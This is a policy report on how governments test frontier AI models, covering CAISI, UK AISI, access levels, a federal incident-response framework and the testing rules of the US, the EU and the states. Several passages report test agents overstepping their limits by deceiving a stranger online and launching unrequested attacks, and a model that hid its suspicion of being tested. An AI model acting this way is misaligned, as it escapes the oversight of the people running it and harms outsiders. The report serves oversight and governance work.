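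The institute has moved towards closed tests. It said in August that anyone who wants internet access for an evaluation will have to justify it, and that it was adding real-time monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. According to Mathur, it ran all its later tests on the Zero Energy range with the internet off. The Astra simulation shows how much testers can still learn from closed tests. But the institute based the simulation on an incident that had already happened, and it acknowledged that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an urgent and unsolved problem.

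### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur during the training and evaluation of agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models securely.

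The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that undermine the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

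The table follows a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, with some details from The Vanguard USA.

| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Give agents only the access they need and restrict them to approved network connections |
| Prepare | 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready | Hold drills, and start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk |
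| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Place decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area |
| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Keep agents from interfering with logs |
| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence | Have people verify key facts, and cross-check them with a model from another family |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Shut down the affected run and pause similar agents |
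| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties | Notify outsiders whose systems the agent compromised |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties, then voluntarily share details with CAISSI and the NSA |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

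The first practice would probably have stopped the UK AISI incident, since a short list of approved connections would have kept the agents away from the maintainer. The third would have shortened the incident. Under the practices, operators should expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, which is reasonable given what happened in July.

The UK AISI incident fits the definition because of the word "implicit". UK AISI had not told its agents how they could use the internet, but most people would understand that a simulated exercise doesn't authorise them to deceive a stranger. Other cases are harder to classify. If one agent plants instructions that a second agent follows, the second has arguably acted on an adversary's orders rather than caused a control incident of its own, even though no human wanted the result. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are also unclear,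 because testers had told Claude to attack what they described as simulated systems.

The TechRadar article objects that the practices are addressed to organisations that train and evaluate agents, while the victims do neither. It also says they should cover the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to act in someone else's system. The eighth practice does tell operators to notify victims and share records with them. But a company that receives a notice still has to find out what happened in its own systems, and the practices give it little help with that.

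Late notice makes this harder. According to the same article, OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A voluntary practice can't prevent such delays. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, though most victims so far have been outside the military.

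The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care, which would give them some force in lawsuits and contracts even without a statute. NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one possible part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm, including when nobody has attacked the AI system itself.

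## What government testers could see, do and publish

In August 2026, UK AISI published an account of how its test agents had acted against strangers on the internet. The same month, members of Congress were asking why the American centre had stopped publishing some of its findings. Because the two bodies began together at Bletchley, test many of the same models and depend on the same companies' consent, the differences between them are useful evidence of what a government needs to become a competent and trusted tester.

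The table draws mainly on the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) and a July comparison by Transformer.

| | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Money per year | Roughly $80–90 million, inferred from published ratios | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan |
| Staff | More than three times the American number | Small, with a strong technical reputation |
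| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Time before release | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 | Up to 30 days for federal testers as a whole, if the developer agrees |
| Leadership in 2026 | A director in post | Two directors gone, an acting head since July |
| Independence | Part of a government department, with close links to the prime minister's office | Part of NIST, with officials asked to report informally to the White House |
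| Publication | Regular results on American and Chinese models | Some results on Chinese models, and general guidance, since June |

### Money, staff and directors

The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the American funding. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counted only the $10 million that Congress provides each year, whereas Transformer added half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. By either calculation, the British budget comes to between $80 million and $90 million.

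Congress also gave the centre $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget therefore stayed the same while the number of developers with testing agreements rose from two to five. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, the most that House spending rules currently allow. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI seems to get.

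Much of that money would go toward hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee that people with the right skills could easily earn more at private companies. He hoped to recruit them for "tours of duty" in government.

One such recruit, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to lead CAISI in April 2026, but the White House forced him out after four days. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. A director's past work for a company he will test is a reasonable concern, though Burns had already given up his financial stake. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, so the centre will have few good candidates if such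 work disqualifies them.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official described the appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

The centre kept testing models through these changes, although people had expected it to turn from safety to accelerating AI under Trump, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer describes the centre's staff, who include the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The small centre also found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The shortage of money probably limits the number of models it can examine closely more than the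 quality of each examination.

### Degrees of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides a tester's access into three parts: access to the model, information about it and time to study it.

Black-box access is the shallowest kind of model access. The tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The tester may be given a version of the model with its safeguards removed, as developers often do for CAISI. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further.

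| What the tester gets | What the tester can find out | What the tester may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | What an ordinary user can make it do | Abilities hidden by safeguards, and any danger before release |
| Early access with safeguards on | How well the safeguards hold | Abilities hidden by safeguards |
| Early access with safeguards reduced | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Abilities that prompts fail to bring out |
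| Some internal signals (grey-box) | How likely the model is to give a particular answer | Abilities that appear only after further training |
| Full access, including the weights (white-box) | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities | How the company trained the model and plans to use it |
| Internal documents | Whether the company's tests support its safety claims | Problems the company never noticed or recorded |

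One of the internal signals is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who collects 100 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing it. With access to the probabilities, the tester can feed in the dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the one-in-1,000 figure directly. This works only for wording the tester has already thought of.

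Deeper access also helps with models that recognise tests. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and detected when the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write that down. An outsider with black-box access couldn't have done this.

The time testers get matters as much as the depth of their access. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers' time with a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours. Testers can start many runs at once, but if the first batch reveals a set-up mistake, they have to fix it and start again. Five days would allow two 42.6-hour batches, one after the other, and leave about a day and a half for repairs and analysis.

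The paper proposes three levels of access for the EU's code of practice, which asks developers to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update. A significant jump in capability would call for grey-box access and substantial information. White-box access and comprehensive information would suit the largest jumps, or cases where the decision to release a model depends on the test. The levels are a sensible guide based on existing literature and discussions with experts, but nobody has measured how many dangers testers would miss at each one.

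If Charnock and colleagues are right about the third level, a government test that can stop a release needs the deepest access. Testers who rely on voluntary access to closed models rarely have it. The American centre can in principle examine the internals of a Chinese open-weight model more freely than those of an American closed one, though only after release and without the developer's documents.

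Developers have some good reasons to limit testers' access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and someone who tests several companies' models might carry knowledge from one company to another. Deeper access also takes up staff time at the developer. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms.

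More access doesn't make up for a badly designed test. In October 2026, UK AISI issued technical guidance on gaps that appear as developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). The institute had run into several gaps in its own testing that year, including cyber tasks that had become too easy for the newest models and internet access it had failed to reconsider.

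### The American request to test first

In September 2026, UK AISI's access came to depend on the American government as well as on the developers. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the story to a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

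The senior official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before American companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The office may have been applying Executive Order 14409. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* says the order asks developers to submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Officials may have counted UK AISI as one of those partners.

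The official's reason has some merit, because a model that finds flaws in common software gives a head start to whoever has it first. But British defenders use much of the same software, and UK AISI can help find weaknesses in the model's safeguards. Testing in sequence also leaves later testers less time before launch. If a developer finished a model 35 days before release and American agencies tested it for the first 30, UK AISI would have five days.

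Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That is a fair answer if the missing models are small updates, but the institute can't confirm this without testing them.

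The administration has since dropped the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately comment, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the original request. UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with restored access, but they don't establish that the institute could again test new models before release. Bloomberg had called the institute the world's best-funded government AI body, but its funding didn't protect it from a change in US policy.

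### The halt to public reports

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had already told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. According to the same article, the announcement of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website because White House officials told CAISI to remove it while they completed the order.

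The centre still published some work during the halt, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research. CAISI and UK AISI issued their assessment of Kimi K3 in July. The centre also helped to produce the DualChem chemistry benchmark and the October practices on incidents, and it published draft guidance on uplift in late November. None of these was the centre's own assessment of a new American model.

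On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The office argued that public findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) linked the change to the lack of a permanent director. The omission is odd because Lutnick had told CAISI to look for foreign influence in adversaries' models.

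There is a good case for some secrecy, because detailed results could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass the tests. But UK AISI regularly publishes success rates for American models without revealing working attacks. American officials could do the same, perhaps after a delay so companies can fix their software.

The administration has also kept its testing rules private. MeriTalk reported that by early August it had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework but had not said what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Five Democratic senators warned that such a "black-box" process might drive customers towards Chinese models. In November Cairncross's office declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September (The Information's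 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without the rules or the results, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the government tests models well.

### The reporting line to the White House

Critics of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry, according to the Associated Press. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

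Events in 2026 support both views. The White House had removed one director and restricted what the centre could publish, so the fear of political control is well founded. But the centre also suffered from being far from senior decision-makers. A national security memo in June named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI, according to the Wall Street Journal. The decision to restrict Anthropic's models that month came out of a struggle for influence among cabinet members, White House advisers and others close to the president, according to Transformer.

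The centre might gain more influence within the government while losing its freedom to tell the public what it finds. That influence would help officials make better decisions, but it would do little to reassure anyone who distrusts them.

A government tester can publish unwelcome results even if it is close to political leaders. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Yet the institute has published results that were awkward for developers and for itself. A similar report from the American centre on a leading American model would be the best evidence that the centre was still independent.

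### What findings have changed

A voluntary tester can influence a developer by finding faults that the developer wants to fix, by publishing its findings or by passing them to officials who can force a change. Since June the American centre has been much less able to publish its findings.

The clearest successes of government testing are the safety changes that companies made. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened safeguards after UK AISI attacked them, and Anthropic built its nuclear classifier from the NNSA's list of warning signs. Many of the accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in describing the work favourably, but they also admitted to specific weaknesses, which makes the accounts more believable. In all these cases the company could make the change without giving up a product.

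Cases in which a testing body's results stopped or delayed a release are harder to find. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence when the administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest models in June. Sy and Hudgins called that step unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Fall then took part in talks with Anthropic about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. His centre's expertise may therefore have mattered more in ending the restrictions than in imposing them. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, but the senators' account doesn't connect that decision to a CAISI finding.

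OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though UK AISI had found that the model carried out unrequested attacks in a simulation. The finding may have contributed to OpenAI's later decision to suspend the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

Developers and testers may influence each other in ways outsiders cannot see. A developer might postpone a launch after a bad result and never explain why. It might also respond to an unwelcome report by giving the tester less time or a weaker version of its next model. A tester that depends on the developer's goodwill therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody tells it to be.

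The Associated Press quoted Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asking what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Part of its role is to use secret knowledge that only governments have, such as knowledge about nuclear weapons. But the record so far suggests that a government tester also needs the attention of officials with legal powers, and the American centre has often lacked that attention.

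On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. But a week later, the federal practices on control incidents still left reporting to the government voluntary unless another law required it. An enforceable duty would give government testers evidence of failures that developers might prefer to keep private.

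## Who sets the testing standards

Any test with consequences depends on four decisions: which risks to look for, which tasks to give the model, what score counts as dangerous, and what happens to a model that reaches that score. A government can assign all four decisions to one body or divide them among several.

Suppose a tester runs a model against 20 simulated hospital networks and the model breaks into 9. The model is too dangerous if the threshold is 8 but acceptable if it is 10. Harder networks would also have changed the outcome. The score has no practical effect if the developer may release the model anyway and nobody else learns the result.

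The table shows who holds each power under the main arrangements of late 2026. The Australian row describes a plan and is based on the assumption that the regulator would make the decisions and the institute would advise.

| Arrangement | Chooses the risks | Writes the tests | Sets the threshold | Decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements with UK AISI or CAISSI | The government, through the body's remit | The testing body | Nobody, in any binding sense | The developer |
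| Executive Order 14409 | The president, who chose only cyber | The Treasury, NSA and CISA, in secret | NSA's director | The developer, though officials help choose early users |
| NIST's public measurement work | NIST and the Commerce Department | NIST, often after public comment | Nobody | Whoever uses the results |
| White House accord | The signatories, in broad terms | The companies and the auditors they hire | The companies | The company, under a committee of its board |
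| EU AI Act and code of practice | The law and the code, with additions by the developer | Mainly the developer | The law decides who is covered, the developer what risk is acceptable | The European Commission |
| California | State law | The developer | The developer | The developer, though the state can penalise breaches of its law |
| Australia's plan | The regulator, with advice | The institute, if its advice rests on its own tests | The regulator, with advice | The regulator |

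No American federal arrangement in the table lets a public tester stop a release. The bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler would change that by generally requiring developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after the administration dropped stricter versions. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory. The draft that Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days of access to a model. He said he didn't want the government to slow down innovation.

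Section 3 of the White House order, which sets out the testing scheme, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They had to consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary acting through NIST's director. NIST, the government's specialist in measurement, was therefore only an adviser on this process.

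The next step is to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies determine the threshold, and the order then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging whether a particular model has passed it, or both, which is how the Federation of American Scientists reads it. The order does not give a score or a public definition of a covered model.

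A developer that joins the scheme can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Protections for confidentiality and intellectual property apply.

The 30-day period in the order ends with the release to partners, though news reports often describe it as ending with the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, officials could have it from 30 January, about two months before the public. The order doesn't set the length of the partners' head start.

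Officials also help the developer choose those partners. The aim is to let important organisations strengthen their defences early, but the order has no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. The danger was plausible in June because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. A company left off the list would have to defend itself against new hacking abilities without the tools its competitors had.

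The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This clause limits only section 3, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one such power, export control, and Anthropic took two models offline. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have no claim under it.

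The best argument for this design is that the NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks, including some that no outsider has seen, and that a short private review gives defenders a head start. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The scheme's main weakness is its coverage. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service report written for members of Congress in July 2026, warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow or the review was too short. It also pointed out that federal systems would become attractive targets if they stored sensitive details of many models.

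### The secrecy dispute

The White House has not made public the August framework that puts section 3 into practice, and would not say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). According to CBS News, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether a company took part.

In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to publish the framework. Its analyst Tim Harper argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. A coalition from the left and the right also called for its publication. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview.

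The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit got the government to hand over 132 pages in September, but officials later refused to release the key documents. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

There are good reasons to keep part of such a scheme secret. A realistic cyber test might contain an unpatched flaw or an attack method that the NSA has learned from foreign hackers. Even a list of topics might reveal which attacks worry American officials most. A developer that has the questions can also train its model to pass.

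These reasons for secrecy apply less strongly to the threshold than to the questions. If a developer knows the threshold and makes its model worse at hacking to stay below it, officials have got what they wanted. The danger is that the developer lowers the score without making the model any worse at hacking. Keeping the questions secret already makes that harder.

The security reasons for secrecy hardly apply to the rest of the framework. An attacker learns nothing useful from the deadline for a review, the criteria officials use to choose trusted partners or how a developer can challenge a mistake.

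De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise modelled on export controls. She accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. Under export controls, the government has for decades published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its methods for assessing a technology classified. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability to show developers when a review applies, and a classified benchmark for the review itself.

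Her proposal would need regular updates, because a model can gain abilities without using more computing power. A capability screen would handle this better, though public cyber tests have become too easy within months. Even an imperfect public screen would help a small developer with no contacts in Washington decide whether to approach the government.

The order is also harder for developers of open-weight models to follow, because it assumes a gradual release, first to the government, then to trusted partners and then to everyone. These developers can follow that sequence only if the partners keep the weights from leaking, since one leaked copy would amount to a public release.

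The secrecy predates this order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements between NIST and the developers did not provide for public transparency about testing. But those agreements had no threshold for deciding which models were covered. Once officials classify some models as covered and help decide who gets them first, the rules affect many companies that took no part in setting them.

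### The NSA as author and examiner

Secrecy matters more when one agency does several jobs. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. No qualified technical expert outside the agency can catch an error.

Such errors are likely. Even UK AISI's Zero Energy range had a misconfigured router, which readers can allow for because the institute disclosed it. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar fault, a harmless model might cross the threshold or a dangerous one might stay below it, and the developer would have little chance of finding out why.

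Outside scrutiny can expose flaws in a government standard, as it did in an older dispute over encryption. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on, including a method the NSA had promoted. In 2007 two cryptographers at Microsoft showed that whoever chose certain numbers in the method could have built in a back door. They could find the weakness only because the standard was public. NIST dropped the method in 2014.

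The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. That interest is another reason to want a second opinion, even if its director wouldn't misuse a review.

The Federation's remedy is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres to assess developers' models before they reach the agencies. Its candidates include the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Agencies with clearances would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the programme through which the federal government approves cloud services after outside assessors have examined them.

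NIST would also consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria that define trusted partners by what they do. A company might then qualify because it runs a power grid or maintains widely used software, rather than because officials favour it.

The Federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. Time may be the harder constraint, since the whole review lasts at most 30 days. The centres don't need developers' money, but several of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find technical mistakes but less able to resist pressure from their own sponsor.

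Publishing the partner criteria would be the easier reform. It would answer Londono's worry about favouritism without revealing a single test question.

### NIST's public measurement work

NIST's approach is nearly the opposite of the NSA's. It publishes draft methods, invites comments and revises them, and use of the final methods is voluntary. CAISSI's drafts on benchmarks and uplift follow this process. ExecutiveGov reports that a task group of the NIST SI Consortium, which brings NIST together with outside organisations, gave feedback on the October practices on agent incidents.

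In July 2026 NIST also launched a testbed programme that measures models' performance on sequestered data, meaning data that it withholds from the developers whose models it tests. This deals with a familiar problem, that models can memorise the answers to public tests and score above their real ability. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 published questions and can solve half of the other 70. It would score 65% on those questions, but only about 50% on new ones of the same difficulty.

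The testbed shows that a testing standard can be public while only the questions stay secret. NIST can publish how it chooses the questions, runs the model and calculates the score. Outsiders can then criticise the method, although they still have to trust that the hidden questions are good.

Jake Taylor's call for public benchmarks fits this approach. The Federation would also rely on NIST, though only for the partner criteria. NIST's work covers only measurement, which is its main weakness. A developer can learn from it how to estimate uplift but not how much is too much. The work can also be slow. Comments on the uplift draft close in February 2027, and a developer may release several models before the final version appears.

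That restraint has some advantages, because a measurement agency that also decided which products could be sold would attract far more lobbying over its methods. Someone else could set a threshold based on NIST's methods, but no federal law on frontier models yet requires anyone to do so.

### Standards written by the companies

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration turned to the developers themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, which the White House calls both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes its four layers:

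- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking or entering systems unexpectedly;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which hears from the auditors and the internal team.

Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides how they are intended to operate. If a company designed a monitor to catch half of its agents' unauthorised connections, and the monitor caught 60%, an auditor could truthfully report that it worked as intended.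 The accord leaves the company to decide whether missing the other 40% is acceptable.

The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
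| 31 December 2026 | Announce how the company will put its internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit. A good auditor could help to write the standards, so this order isn't necessarily a fault. But an auditor who has advised on a standard is less independent when judging it.

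The scope of the standards is also unsettled. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", and the statement mentions cybersecurity and biosecurity, but the areas have not been fully defined, according to a Semafor story relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). A company could therefore meet the deadlines and still leave out a risk that a government tester would have included.

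According to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the White House statement, the signatories stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. Common standards would make one company's audit comparable with another's. But Crowell & Moring warn that rivals who meet regularly to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

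The best argument for company standards is that they can cover activities that government tests don't, such as the private evaluations that led to the July 2026 break-ins. The accord covers training as well as release. The companies' engineers know which systems an agent can access, and they can change a control within days.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considered it positive in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. His support is consistent with his criticism of the June order, because self-regulation gives officials fewer chances to punish a company they dislike.

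The accord's weakness is that a company faces no legal penalty if it misses a deadline or sets itself an easy standard. The Biden administration had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July and September 2023. The new accord is more specific about audits and boards, and it includes dates, so outsiders will at least be able to see on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor, if the companies announce it.

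The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. Congress already has similar proposals. The FRONTIER Act includes internal risk management and independent evaluation, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would add independent audits and security testing. Neither had become law by early December. The task force, which Trump announced on 4 October, was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so its advice should arrive soon after the January deadlines.

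### Europe's code and enforcement powers

The European Union has gone furthest in attaching legal consequences to tests that developers largely design. Under its 2024 AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its faults, and reduce the risks.

The law's computing-power threshold is public and easy to calculate, unlike the NSA's. But computing power doesn't measure what a model can do, so the law may cover a large harmless model and miss a smaller dangerous one. The Commission can therefore also designate models on other grounds.

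Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, limit the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

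This arrangement combines the developer's knowledge with an authority it can't simply ignore. The developer does most of the testing, so the Commission doesn't have to keep up with every new method, but the Commission can check the work when it has doubts. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary code of practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act applies to companies whether they sign or not.

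The main weakness is that each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could get the same test result and reach different conclusions, and the Commission would have to show why one of them was wrong. To do that, it needs experts who understand the tests at least as well as the developer's staff. The Commission is trying to hire the same experts that the British and American bodies have struggled to recruit.

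A developer can also respond to strict rules by releasing a model late in Europe, or not at all. That protects Europeans from some misuse but not from an attacker who uses the model elsewhere.

### Audit laws in California and Illinois

American states have passed their own laws while Congress debates. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use, and to report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties from a company that breaks the law. It chose which risks companies must assess but lets each company set its own tests and thresholds.

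In October 2026 California added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois has gone further than most states by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. California's process regulates auditors without prescribing the tests they use. That is attractive because AI tests go out of date within a year, and a state can check an auditor's competence and independence without knowing which tests will matter next. It also addresses the fear, shared by Anthropic and supporters of private auditing, that developers will seek out lenient auditors.

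Even a competent auditor needs a standard to audit against. If the developer sets that standard, the audit has the same weakness as one under the White House accord, though the state can at least penalize a developer for lying or refusing an audit. State officials also have no access of their own to classified tests, so state laws are better suited to checking a company's procedures than to assessing weapons risks.

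The states' main opponent is the federal government. The White House's National Policy Framework for AI, as summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. Congress has not enacted it. If Congress enacted it before passing federal requirements, the only remaining US rules on frontier testing might be voluntary. Anthropic's Amodei, among others, opposes such broad pre-emption.

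### Australia's regulator and institute

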